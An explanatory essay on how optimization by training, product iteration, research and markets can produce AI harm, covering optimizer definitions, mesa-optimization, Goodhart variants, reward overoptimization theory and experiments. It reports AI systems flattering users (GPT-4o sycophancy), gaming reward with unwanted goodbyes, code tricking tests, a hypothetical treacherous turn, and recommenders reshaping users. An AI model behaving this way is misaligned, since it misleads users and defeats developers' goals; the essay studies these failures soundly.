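# AI risk from optimization by developers, training and markets

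## What is the difference between a system that optimizes and one that has been optimized?

AI developers choose a score, run a procedure that adjusts a model to raise it, and keep the result. They rarely write down in full how the model should behave. The same thing happens on larger scales. Product teams keep the version that users rate highest, researchers build on the methods that top benchmark tables, and investors fund firms whose revenue grows. This kind of selection can do harm even if none of the AI systems involved has aims of its own, and researchers disagree about how bad the harm could get.

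An *optimization process* is any procedure that repeatedly changes or selects things so that some score rises, whether or not anyone involved plans the result. The score is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the *true goal*, which people care about but usually cannot measure directly. For example, a chatbot company may care whether its product helps people but use thumbs-up ratings as the score because it can count them.

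The *Goodhart effect* occurs when selecting for a proxy weakens or even reverses its link to the goal. For example, ratings that tracked helpfulness among ordinary answers may track flattery among answers selected for high ratings.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an example. For an update to its model GPT-4o, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). The company withdrew the update within days.

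That account does not require GPT-4o to have sought anyone's approval. It may have been an *optimized artifact*, a thing that an optimization process has shaped but that does not itself search for ways to raise a score. An *optimizing model* is an AI model that searches the actions open to it for those that best serve some objective.

### The bottle cap

A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for anything. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan argues that the cap is a rigid object and that the optimizing happened earlier, when somebody designed it. He uses the example, which came out of a conversation with his fellow researcher Abram Demski, to reject a definition on which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. The cap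 meets this definition because the water would spill or evaporate without it.

Filan did not think the bottle cap example was conclusive. A defender could reply that a thing counts as an optimizer only if "optimizer" is the simplest description of it, and "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap. Filan therefore added another example, his own liver. A liver is complicated, and without one he would earn nothing and his bank balance would fall, but it seems wrong to call the liver a maximizer of bank balances.

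The definition also excludes some real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adapts the Frankfurt case, an example from the philosophy of free will in which a person chooses to do something that a hidden backup would otherwise have forced them to do. If a similar backup stands behind an optimizer, removing the optimizer doesn't change the outcome, even though it was optimizing.

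Filan wanted a definition based on a program's internal workings, so that an engineer could tell from the code, before running it, whether the program optimizes. He worried that someone could train a controller, see it score well and deploy it without noticing that the controller itself searches for actions that do well on some other metric. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced such a definition.

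### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argued that the word "optimizer" lumps together two different processes. *Selection* means trying many candidates, scoring each and keeping the best. The model case is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly proposes a solution and gets a score for it. Bad candidates waste only time, because only the final output matters. *Control* means steering a single course of events. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to steer during its only flight. It cannot try ten paths and keep the best, and each correction changes what it can still reach.

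A thermostat is a simple control system. It switches the heating on or off when the temperature strays from its setting, and it has no list of options to compare. Demski describes plants as very complicated thermostats, which achieve difficult things in a difficult environment although no part of them visibly represents a target.

A chess engine combines control and selection. It acts as a controller over the course of the game, because every move counts and it cannot take one back. It uses selection to choose each move, by evaluating many possible continuations. Demski thinks putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build a powerful controller.

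Evolution is selection without a planner. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and over many generations the survivors come to fit their surroundings. Evolution also complicates Demski's distinction between selection and control. It happens live, so the two can't be separated by saying that selection runs offline, with only the end product mattering, while control happens live. Demski ended up unsure whether the two words name different kinds of object or different ways of analysing the same one.

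The distinction matters for safety. Demski suggested that a model like a thermostat or a plant might push powerfully towards something its makers never intended, and that the result could be severe. But it would not plan a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while it is weak because it has worked out that doing so serves its aims for now. Demski added that nobody understood such systems well enough to be confident about this.

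### Systems with no separate optimizer

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an *optimizing system* as a whole physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting states (the basin of attraction) into a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. Flint does not try to identify which object in the system is the optimizer.

His smallest example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at the same answer, where most software would crash or return nonsense. A building crew also recovers from interference. If someone removes a wall at night, the crew puts up a new one in the morning. The bottle cap doesn't, because nothing brings back a water molecule that gets out of the bottle.

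Some optimizing systems can be divided into an engine that optimizes and an object it works on, such as a robot and the vase it moves. Flint calls this *duality*, and a tree lacks it. A tree cut at the trunk can grow a new one, so it tends robustly towards full size, but no part of it optimizes the rest. DNA is hard to single out as the optimizer because nearly every cell holds a copy and it does nothing without the machinery around it. Natural selection explains how the tree came to exist, but it isn't what makes this particular tree grow. As for Filan's liver, Flint holds that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and compares asking which organ is the optimizer to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

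Flint's account of optimization suits a market or a research community, where replacing any one participant may leave the overall direction unchanged. But it also counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak optimizing system, because Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. And it seems to exclude a program that finds the maximum of a function by algebra in one step, since there is no path along which to disturb it. So even a convincing case that a process is an optimizing system doesn't establish whether it is dangerous.

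### The training process and the model it produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applies the bottle-cap point to neural networks. It counts a system as an optimizer only if the system internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. By this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal algorithm, not its outward behaviour. The learning algorithm qualifies because it searches through settings of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does. An image classifier trained this way generally does not qualify.

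Sometimes, though, training might produce a network that runs its own search. There would then be two optimizers: the learning algorithm, or *base optimizer*, and the trained network, or *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). Programmers specify the base optimizer's objective, but nobody specifies the mesa-optimizer's, which is whatever objective the network's internal search happens to use. Training shows only that this objective coincided with high scores on the training tasks.

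Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. An agent that searches for routes to red things earns the full reward. In mazes with blue doors and other red objects, the same agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

Hubinger and colleagues also drew an analogy with evolution, but warned that it would not hold up if examined closely. Selection for reproductive success produced plants, which follow fixed heuristics, and humans, whose brains plan and who sometimes decide not to have children. How readily ordinary training produces models that optimize is a separate, disputed question.

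### Why the line is hard to draw

The 2019 paper acknowledged that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition and that neural networks were hard to interpret. Researchers have since become better at tracing what happens inside trained networks, and they often find a mixture.

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero is a good example because its designers built the search as a separate part. In normal play, a neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions while a tree search explores them. The developers train the network to predict which moves the search will favour. The network still plays strongly without the search, which makes it look like a system that has been optimized, a store of good chess habits.

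*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that the network represents future moves internally and, in some positions, relies on them to choose its current move. A probe, a small model trained to read the network's internal activity, predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network finds a single best line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced the look-ahead as far as seven moves and reported evidence that the network considers several lines of play.

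In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) then showed that other learned tendencies can override this look-ahead. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move appears in the network's middle layers but disappears from its final output, often replaced by a quieter move. The look-ahead works normally in these positions. In 97.0% of them, the network rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it picks. When the researchers steered the network against its learned preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. So a network can look ahead, estimate which outcome is better, and still choose an action it rates lower. Whether to call it an optimizing model seems to depend on the position.

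Language models are harder to classify. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning without writing out its plan only if its internal representation of a coming word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. Given the opening "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen-3 activates features for "accountant" and so writes "an" rather than "a". The smallest versions always write "a". In rhyming couplets, even the large versions seldom plan far ahead.

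*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar short-sightedness in reasoning. In one task, models must determine whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence. Models that answer directly do about as well as chance. When models count in writing, a probe can read the answer from their internal states only after the final count. One digit earlier, the probe's accuracy is close to chance.

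Those results describe what a model computes without writing out its steps, but developers also run language models as agents. Software gives the model a task, lets it write a plan, executes its commands and returns the results so that the model can revise. Such an agent can compare options, abandon failures and recover from interruptions, which is search in the ordinary sense. But the search runs across the network, the text it has written and the software loop around it, and the objective may be just a sentence in a prompt. Parameters that behave as an artifact when they complete a phrase can therefore behave as part of an optimizer when they run inside such a loop.

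### Four nested processes

Whatever goes on inside a commercial model, it also sits within several optimization processes. Four matter here, from the innermost outwards.

| Process | What varies | The score | Who or what selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Settings of the model's parameters | Prediction error, or reward signals for its outputs | The learning algorithm, automatically |
| Product iteration | Candidate models, prompts and features | Internal evaluations, user ratings, usage | Staff who decide what to launch |
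| The research field | Architectures, training methods, datasets | Benchmark results, publication, adoption | Reviewers, and researchers who build on what did well |
| The market | Products, firms, business strategies | Revenue, user numbers, investment | Customers and investors, with bankruptcy removing some losers |

The GPT-4o episode shows how the inner two fit together. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI has the model write responses, rates them by a weighted set of reward signals, and updates the model to make high-rated responses more likely. Staff test many small changes separately, combine them into a candidate, and run it on evaluation datasets, which the company treats as "a proxy" for usefulness. Experts talk to the candidate, and a small number of users try it in an A/B test, a live comparison between versions. People then decide whether to launch it. In April 2025, some of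 the expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the evaluations and user tests looked good, and OpenAI launched it.

The research field, the market and product iteration together make up the *outer loop*, the search over models, methods and products that people, firms or automated systems carry out around the training of any single model. No one runs the field or the market the way a company runs a launch.

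*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on nested optimization, offers a fairly hopeful view of such arrangements. A slow outer test, such as death or bankruptcy, constrains a fast inner process. The outer test provides little information per case but measures the real outcome, while the inner process learns quickly from a score that may be misleading. On this view, a product team that chased a bad metric for long enough would bankrupt its firm. How reassuring this is depends on what the outer test measures. Bankruptcy directly shows whether a firm can pay its debts, but it is only a proxy for whether the firm's products are good for people.

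The three outer processes involve people with their own plans, who also set up the training runs. Any of the four processes may or may not contain an AI model that searches for ways to raise a score. In this debate, catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Which of the four processes, if any, must contain such a model for a catastrophe to follow?

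## When does hard selection on a proxy defeat the goal behind it?

Training, product iteration, research and markets all keep whatever scores well on some proxy. As selection gets harder, results on the true goal may keep improving, stop improving, or end up worse than they were before any selection. The outcome depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed and on what can be sacrificed to raise the score.

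### Four variants of the Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) divides the effect into four variants. The *regressional* variant arises because a proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for high scores also selects for large errors. The student with the best exam mark probably knows the subject well, but was probably also lucky with the questions. The *extremal* variant arises when selection reaches values far outside the range in which people saw the proxy and the goal move together. Longer chatbot answers may be more helpful between one line and one page, but that doesn't mean a forty-page answer is better still.

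In the *causal* variant, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. A thermometer reading rises with a patient's fever, but cooling the thermometer does not lower the fever. In the *adversarial* variant, other agents with their own goals learn what the selector measures and exploit it.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) retells a well-known adversarial case. In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for each dead rat and later for each rat's tail. Soon live rats without tails were running through the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the money. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders set their rats free and the population surged.

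Only the adversarial variant needs a second agent. The other three can occur with a single selector and a pool of passive candidates.

### Proxy failure without intent

John and colleagues call it *proxy failure* when a proxy diverges from its goal. They describe every case in terms of a regulator, a goal, a proxy, and a set of agents that the regulator rewards or selects according to the proxy. In Hanoi, the agents were people who understood the bounty. But by their definition, agents need not be conscious or even active, as long as they can produce a high proxy score in more than one way.

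The videos on a social media platform count as agents in this sense, even though they have no plans. The company wants to entertain its users but promotes videos by clicks and viewing time, so videos that attract clicks without entertaining anyone will spread. In some plants and mammals, the mother's body favours embryos that give off a certain chemical signal, which is a proxy for the offspring's quality. Embryos that signal strongly without being healthier benefit from this, although neither mother nor embryo intends it.

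The paper's central claim is that selecting on an imperfect proxy creates a pressure that makes the proxy worse. The proxy diverges from the goal only where nothing in the system counterbalances that pressure. John and colleagues chose the word "failure" by analogy with market failure, which is usually partial. The similar cases they collect from many fields are good evidence that proxy failure doesn't require intent, but calculating how much damage a given amount of selection will do requires a mathematical model.

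### Keeping the best of n

Suppose a developer generates n candidate answers, scores each one with a proxy and keeps the highest scorer. Each proxy score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 100 candidates, the winner's proxy score averages about 3.5 and its true quality about 1.8. With 10,000 candidates, the averages are about 5.4 and 2.7.

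Quality and error are interchangeable here, so a high total is as likely to come from one as from the other, and true quality rises half as much as the proxy. Anyone who took the proxy at face value would overestimate the winner. But true quality keeps rising as n grows, so the regressional variant alone does not make harder selection harmful.

The error could instead be *heavy-tailed*, with quality distributed as before. This means that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. For example, the chance that an error exceeds x might be 1/x² for every x above 1. The largest error among 10,000 candidates is then typically a little over 100, and tens of points above the next largest. Quality scores rarely go beyond 4 in either direction, so the candidate with the largest error nearly always wins. Since error and quality are independent, the winner's quality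 is close to that of a candidate picked at random.

| Candidates (n) | Selection in bits | Divergence in nats | Proxy, normal error | Goal, normal error | Goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

With heavy-tailed error, choosing among only ten candidates would have done better than any row of the table. As selection gets harder, the average goal value rises at first and then falls back towards zero, its value without selection.

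The table gives selection pressure in two units. Picking one candidate out of n takes log2 n bits, so each doubling of n adds one bit. Machine learning researchers more often use the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the distribution of ordinary ones. For the best of n, the usual formula is log n − (n−1)/n, in nats, using natural logarithms. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives this as an upper bound rather than the exact value. Neither unit is enough to predict the outcome, since the same 13.3 bits of selection raise the goal by 2.7 with one kind of error and by 0.03 with the other.

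### Theorems about light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of this contrast. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, and then train a language model to score highly on it. Developers commonly add a penalty on the KL divergence from the original language model, hoping that a model that stays close to the original will keep giving answers that the reward model scores accurately.

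Their result for heavy tails undermines that hope. If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the original. One can construct it by making answers whose reward exceeds a huge threshold t occur with total probability c/t, where c is the desired increase in average reward. Each of these answers is worth at least t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average. As t grows, they make up a smaller share of the output and the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors while true quality is light-tailed, the new model is on average no better than the original.

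Light tails rule this out, because a limited divergence then allows only a limited gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues also show that the expected quality of the best penalized model grows without limit as the penalty goes to zero, provided that quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and the proxy's distribution is continuous.

They obtain similar results for a cruder kind of selection, which keeps only the candidates above a threshold, again assuming that quality and error are independent. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the candidates kept returns to that of the unselected pool if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of quality, and grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough.

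The heavy-tail theorem shows that useless models with high reward exist close to the original model, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence from the original will more likely grow together under an ordinary fixed penalty on divergence, which leaves room for quality to improve. A reward function with an upper bound also avoids the problem.

Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The rewards mostly looked close to normally distributed, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. An automated search for strings with extreme rewards found little. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would take more than 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward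 by less than 0.03. This suggests that the errors of these reward models are light-tailed too. It does not show that the errors are independent of quality, which the researchers doubt.

Tails range continuously from normal to extremely heavy. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this range with a parameter θ, where the chance of exceeding x falls roughly like exp(−x^θ). The largest of n draws can then grow as fast as (log n)^(1/θ). For normal variables θ is 2, so the maximum grows like the square root of log n, which is about 3 for 10,000 draws. If θ is one half, it grows like the square of log n, which is about 85 for the same number of draws. They also prove that limiting the Rényi divergence instead of the KL divergence can contain rewards in cases where a KL limit fails. Their experiments include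 rewards deliberately made heavy-tailed, so they do not show how common such rewards are in practice.

### What changes when error depends on quality

The independence assumption matters because a proxy's errors may well be related to what it measures. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They model selection as keeping only candidates whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and they distinguish four possible outcomes as the threshold rises.

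| Outcome | Proxy–goal correlation among the survivors | Average goal among the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The best-of-n example with normal errors is a benign case. The correlation between proxy and goal is about 0.7 across all candidates, but about 0.25 among those with a proxy score above 5. The proxy can therefore barely rank these top candidates, though they are much better than average. The heavy-tailed example is a weak case, because the average goal value drifts back to its level without selection.

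Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that when the goal and the error are jointly normal, the average goal among survivors approaches a fixed fraction of the threshold. The fraction is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, it is one half, as in the example. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. The example's equal variances don't meet that assumption, but symmetry also gives one half.

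The fraction does not depend on the threshold. So when the goal and the error are jointly normal, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never becomes harmful, however hard anyone selects on it. In that case, a proxy can do harm only if it was negatively correlated with the goal from the start. A proxy can work at first and backfire later only if the relationship between the goal and the error changes at some point.

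Majka and El-Mhamdi construct one example of the strong case. The goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it cannot fall below zero. The error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. As the threshold m rises, the average goal among the survivors shrinks like (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and b here sets how quickly the error's tail thins out. With η = 1, b = 3 and a threshold of 10, the average goal falls from 1 to about 0.01. A larger b makes the error's tail lighter, yet the average goal falls faster, so most of the damage comes from large errors occurring where the goal is low.

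A real process could work this way. For example, a program written to trick its tests may earn a perfect score without containing a working solution, so the error is largest where the true value is lowest. But we cannot tell from one constructed distribution how often the errors of real proxies have this form.

### Over-optimization curves

The best-known measurements come from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). People's true preferences are expensive to measure repeatedly, so Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model as a stand-in. They trained other reward models on its judgements, then optimized against these proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. Over-optimization is the last stage, when the proxy still rises while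 the goal declines.

The square root arises because the largest of n normal draws grows roughly like the square root of 2 log n, and log n is nearly the divergence of best-of-n selection. The decline that followed was an empirical finding. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, but found no simple law for its effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the proxy was trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers, and K is the permitted divergence, the achievable gain in gold reward scales as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. The argument for the limit has two halves:

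- A divergence of K allows an average gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations of the gold reward. With 10,000 candidates the formula gives K = 8.2 and a limit of about 4.05, and a perfect scorer would reach 3.85.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the quality of any others. The gain therefore cannot exceed what one would get by finding the best of those 2M, which is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean.

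Once K passes log M, the data has no more information to guide optimization, and optimizing further risks favouring the proxy's mistakes. When to stop therefore depends on how much data the proxy was built on. Extra data helps slowly because of the logarithm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 40%.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its choices. They used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of selection. The law explained 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks with noise-free labels and about 95% with noisy labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M fits almost as well, so the precise formula remains uncertain.

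The theory assumes normally distributed gold rewards, which excludes heavy tails. The experiments select or reweight finished answers without training a language model, and they use a reward model in place of human judgment throughout. The results support a limit on the useful gain, but not a general law about how far performance on the goal falls after the peak.

### Proxies that leave something out

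The selection discussed so far picks from candidates whose quality is already fixed. Many processes instead raise the score by reallocating resources, which adds another source of harm. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed this harm in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), and the philosopher Sven Neth restates and criticizes their results in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

In the model, a state of the world consists of several features, each a number with a minimum value. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. A cost function limits which combinations of features are possible. Utility, proxy and cost are all continuous, and each increases with every feature it depends on.

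Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If some missing feature were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources. Using those resources on a feature in the proxy would then raise the proxy, so the original state could not have been the maximum. For example, if a department counts publications and ignores originality, it can raise the count by moving any time still spent on originality into writing more papers.

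The proof also covers proxies that are merely correlated with the goal, because it does not require utility to increase with the features in the proxy. For example, if people care only about x and the process maximizes only y, the process drives x to its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then argue that such optimization eventually harms the true goal. They rely on a condition called *compactness*, which requires that, for any level of utility, the states that are at least that good and that the cost function allows form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, nobody can keep trading one feature for another forever without utility dropping. They show that under this condition, for every proxy and every level of utility, there is some feature missing from the proxy such that, if the feature's lower bound is low enough, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes utility to that level or below and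 keeps it there. They also show the converse, that this result holds only if the compactness condition does.

Neth objects that the result depends entirely on the clause about the lower bound. In his example, the features are happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and feasible states must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state has both features at about 3.32, for a utility of about 6.64. If only happiness can be measured, the proxy is x, and maximizing it gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0.

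In a world that starts at (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. If the process uses up the spare resources first, utility climbs to almost 6.6 before beauty starts to decline, so this small model produces a rise and fall even without random error. But in a world that starts at (2, 2), optimizing the same proxy to the same extreme raises utility slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

The zero bound on beauty limits the loss. If beauty could fall to −10, maximizing the proxy would raise happiness only from 4.25 to 4.32 and would lower total utility to about −5.7. The process would trade ten units of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, because the proxy does not include beauty.

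Neth also objects that compactness excludes reasonable goals. It rules out every utility function with a floor, but proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He shows this by squeezing x + y into a range between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, but the ranking of states and the harm from maximizing x are unchanged.

He proposes two replacement conditions. *Minimal balance* holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one missing feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then always falls short of the best possible outcome. *Actual balance* holds if some missing feature is above its minimum at the starting point, and every feasible state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than the starting point. Maximizing the proxy then ends in a worse state than doing nothing. The world at (3, 3) meets both conditions, while the world at (2, 2) meets only minimal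 balance.

Even when there is a trade-off, maximising the proxy can lead to the best outcome. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. A unit of y uses as much of the limit as a unit of x but adds twice as much utility, so putting everything into y is the right choice, even though the proxy ignores x.

Actual balance seems plausible for many real proxies, since most working institutions and products have some valuable qualities that nobody measures. But Neth's results, like those he criticizes, concern the long run and leave open how quickly the harm arrives. They also rest on the assumption that the optimizing process controls every feature. Neth accepts that a real process may lack the control to drive every neglected feature to its minimum, though he thinks it unwise to count on that.

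### An imperfect proxy is not enough

A proxy can be wrong about every answer and still be harmless. Wahi gives the simplest example, a score that always exceeds the true value by the same amount. It ranks every answer correctly, so no amount of selection on it can lower the true value of the chosen answer. He also cites Khalaf and colleagues, who found four possible patterns as selection among generated answers increases. True value can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline immediately, or decline and then improve.

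Distance from the starting model is an unreliable guide too. A model can move far in directions where the scorer is accurate, or move only slightly and reach a flaw in the scorer. Wahi reports that, in a working product, one automatic revision to a prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was the actual task, did not change, so the revision wasted effort but did no measured harm.

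*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a strong Goodhart effect is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Developers cannot write down the true goal, so they cannot know the tail of the proxy's error, and human preferences have many dimensions along which an error could grow. The paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

Maier and colleagues' premise supports caution better than it supports their prediction, because not knowing the shape of the error is no evidence that it has the worst shape. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also looked light-tailed. Maier and colleagues use "strong" in a weaker sense than Majka and El-Mhamdi do. They call the effect strong once further optimization lowers the expected value of the goal. The heavy-tailed best-of-n example meets that standard as soon as it passes its peak,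 but it only loses its earlier gains and never ends up worse than random choice.

Selection pushes the goal below its starting point only under further conditions. When a process picks from a fixed pool, the candidates that the proxy overrates most must tend to be worse than average, and the errors must be large enough to determine which candidate is selected. When a process reallocates resources, raising the proxy must use up something valuable that the proxy omits, the gain on the proxy must be worth less than that loss, and the omitted feature must have enough room to fall. If that feature has a high minimum or was already low, optimizing even a badly incomplete proxy can do some good.

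## What does training select for if the model wants nothing?

Picking the best of n answers leaves the model unchanged, while training changes it so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more common in the next round.

### How an update strengthens a behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a typical round has four steps:

1. The model produces answers, with some randomness.
2. A scorer gives each answer a number, the *reward*.
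3. The learning algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of those answers.
4. It shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

A toy chatbot has a single parameter, θ, which sets the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) that a reply ends with a goodbye. Replies with a goodbye receive an average reward of r₁, and other replies receive r₀. Under REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, each update changes θ by an average of α·p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀), where α is the step size. If goodbyes earn more reward, θ rises and goodbyes become more common.

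The model doesn't need to know it is being scored, because the reward enters the calculation after it has answered. Because of the factor p, a behaviour that never occurs cannot become more common, so training works on things the model already does occasionally.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot partly on a prediction of whether users would react to a message with a heart. In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, and answered a user who kept typing gibberish with one goodbye after another. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

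In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to give hearts when they end a pleasant conversation. This resembles the causal variant of the Goodhart effect, since ending a conversation does not make it pleasant.

Han and colleagues repeatedly had the model write four replies, picked the best and trained on it. If replies with goodbyes always scored highest and the model copied the winners perfectly, their share would rise from 1% to about 4% after one round, 15% after two and 47% after three. The actual rise was much smaller. The researchers also rewarded helpfulness and safety, and penalized drift from the original model.

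Another production team found a similar bias. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026). The team did not train directly on such signals and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

### Turner's argument about reward

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that the agent need not care about the reward itself. Textbooks often describe a reinforcement learning agent as trying to maximize its reward. Turner argued that this description confuses the training procedure with the agent it produces.

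Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. At those moments the robot's computations are mostly about trash, so training strengthens routines for recognizing trash and picking it up. Later the robot may learn what the button does, but training has not strengthened any tendency to seek the button. A robot that cares about putting trash away could also foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead, which would leave trash lying around.

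Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not make reward their primary aim, just as evolution did not make reproducing the primary aim of humans. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, so we cannot tell from high scores alone which of these things an agent seeks, as with the maze agent rewarded for reaching red doors.

Theorems prove that some algorithms eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner thinks these theorems don't apply in practice, because they require far more exploration than any real agent could survive. If they applied to people, anyone whose brain would find cocaine rewarding would eventually travel across the world to get it.

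A sceptical commenter on the essay agreed that learned behaviour probably isn't pure optimization, but pointed out that developers use gradient descent to find behaviour that earns a lot of reward. This reply is strongest when the training reward doesn't match the task. If graders sometimes reward a convincing wrong answer, an agent that aims for what graders like will outscore one that aims only to be right, and training will favour it.

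Turner accepted that training on many different tasks might strengthen reward-seeking, since reward may be all that the tasks have in common. He also noted that he hadn't analysed pretrained language models. These models learn about rewards and human raters before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that it can strengthen. He later limited the essay to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a planner that predicts rewards. A system that plans by searching for the highest predicted reward does optimize for reward, because its designers built it to.

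Even if Turner's argument is correct, we can infer little from it about whether users are safe. Even without wanting heart reactions, the Meta chatbot could have said goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

### An incentive that only the outer loop responds to

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports experiments on learners so simple that it makes little sense to ask what they want. It studies *auto-induced distributional shift*, in which an algorithm's outputs change the data it later receives. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. The paper calls the incentive to change users *present* if doing so would raise the score, and *hidden* from a learner that would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited capacity and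 training.

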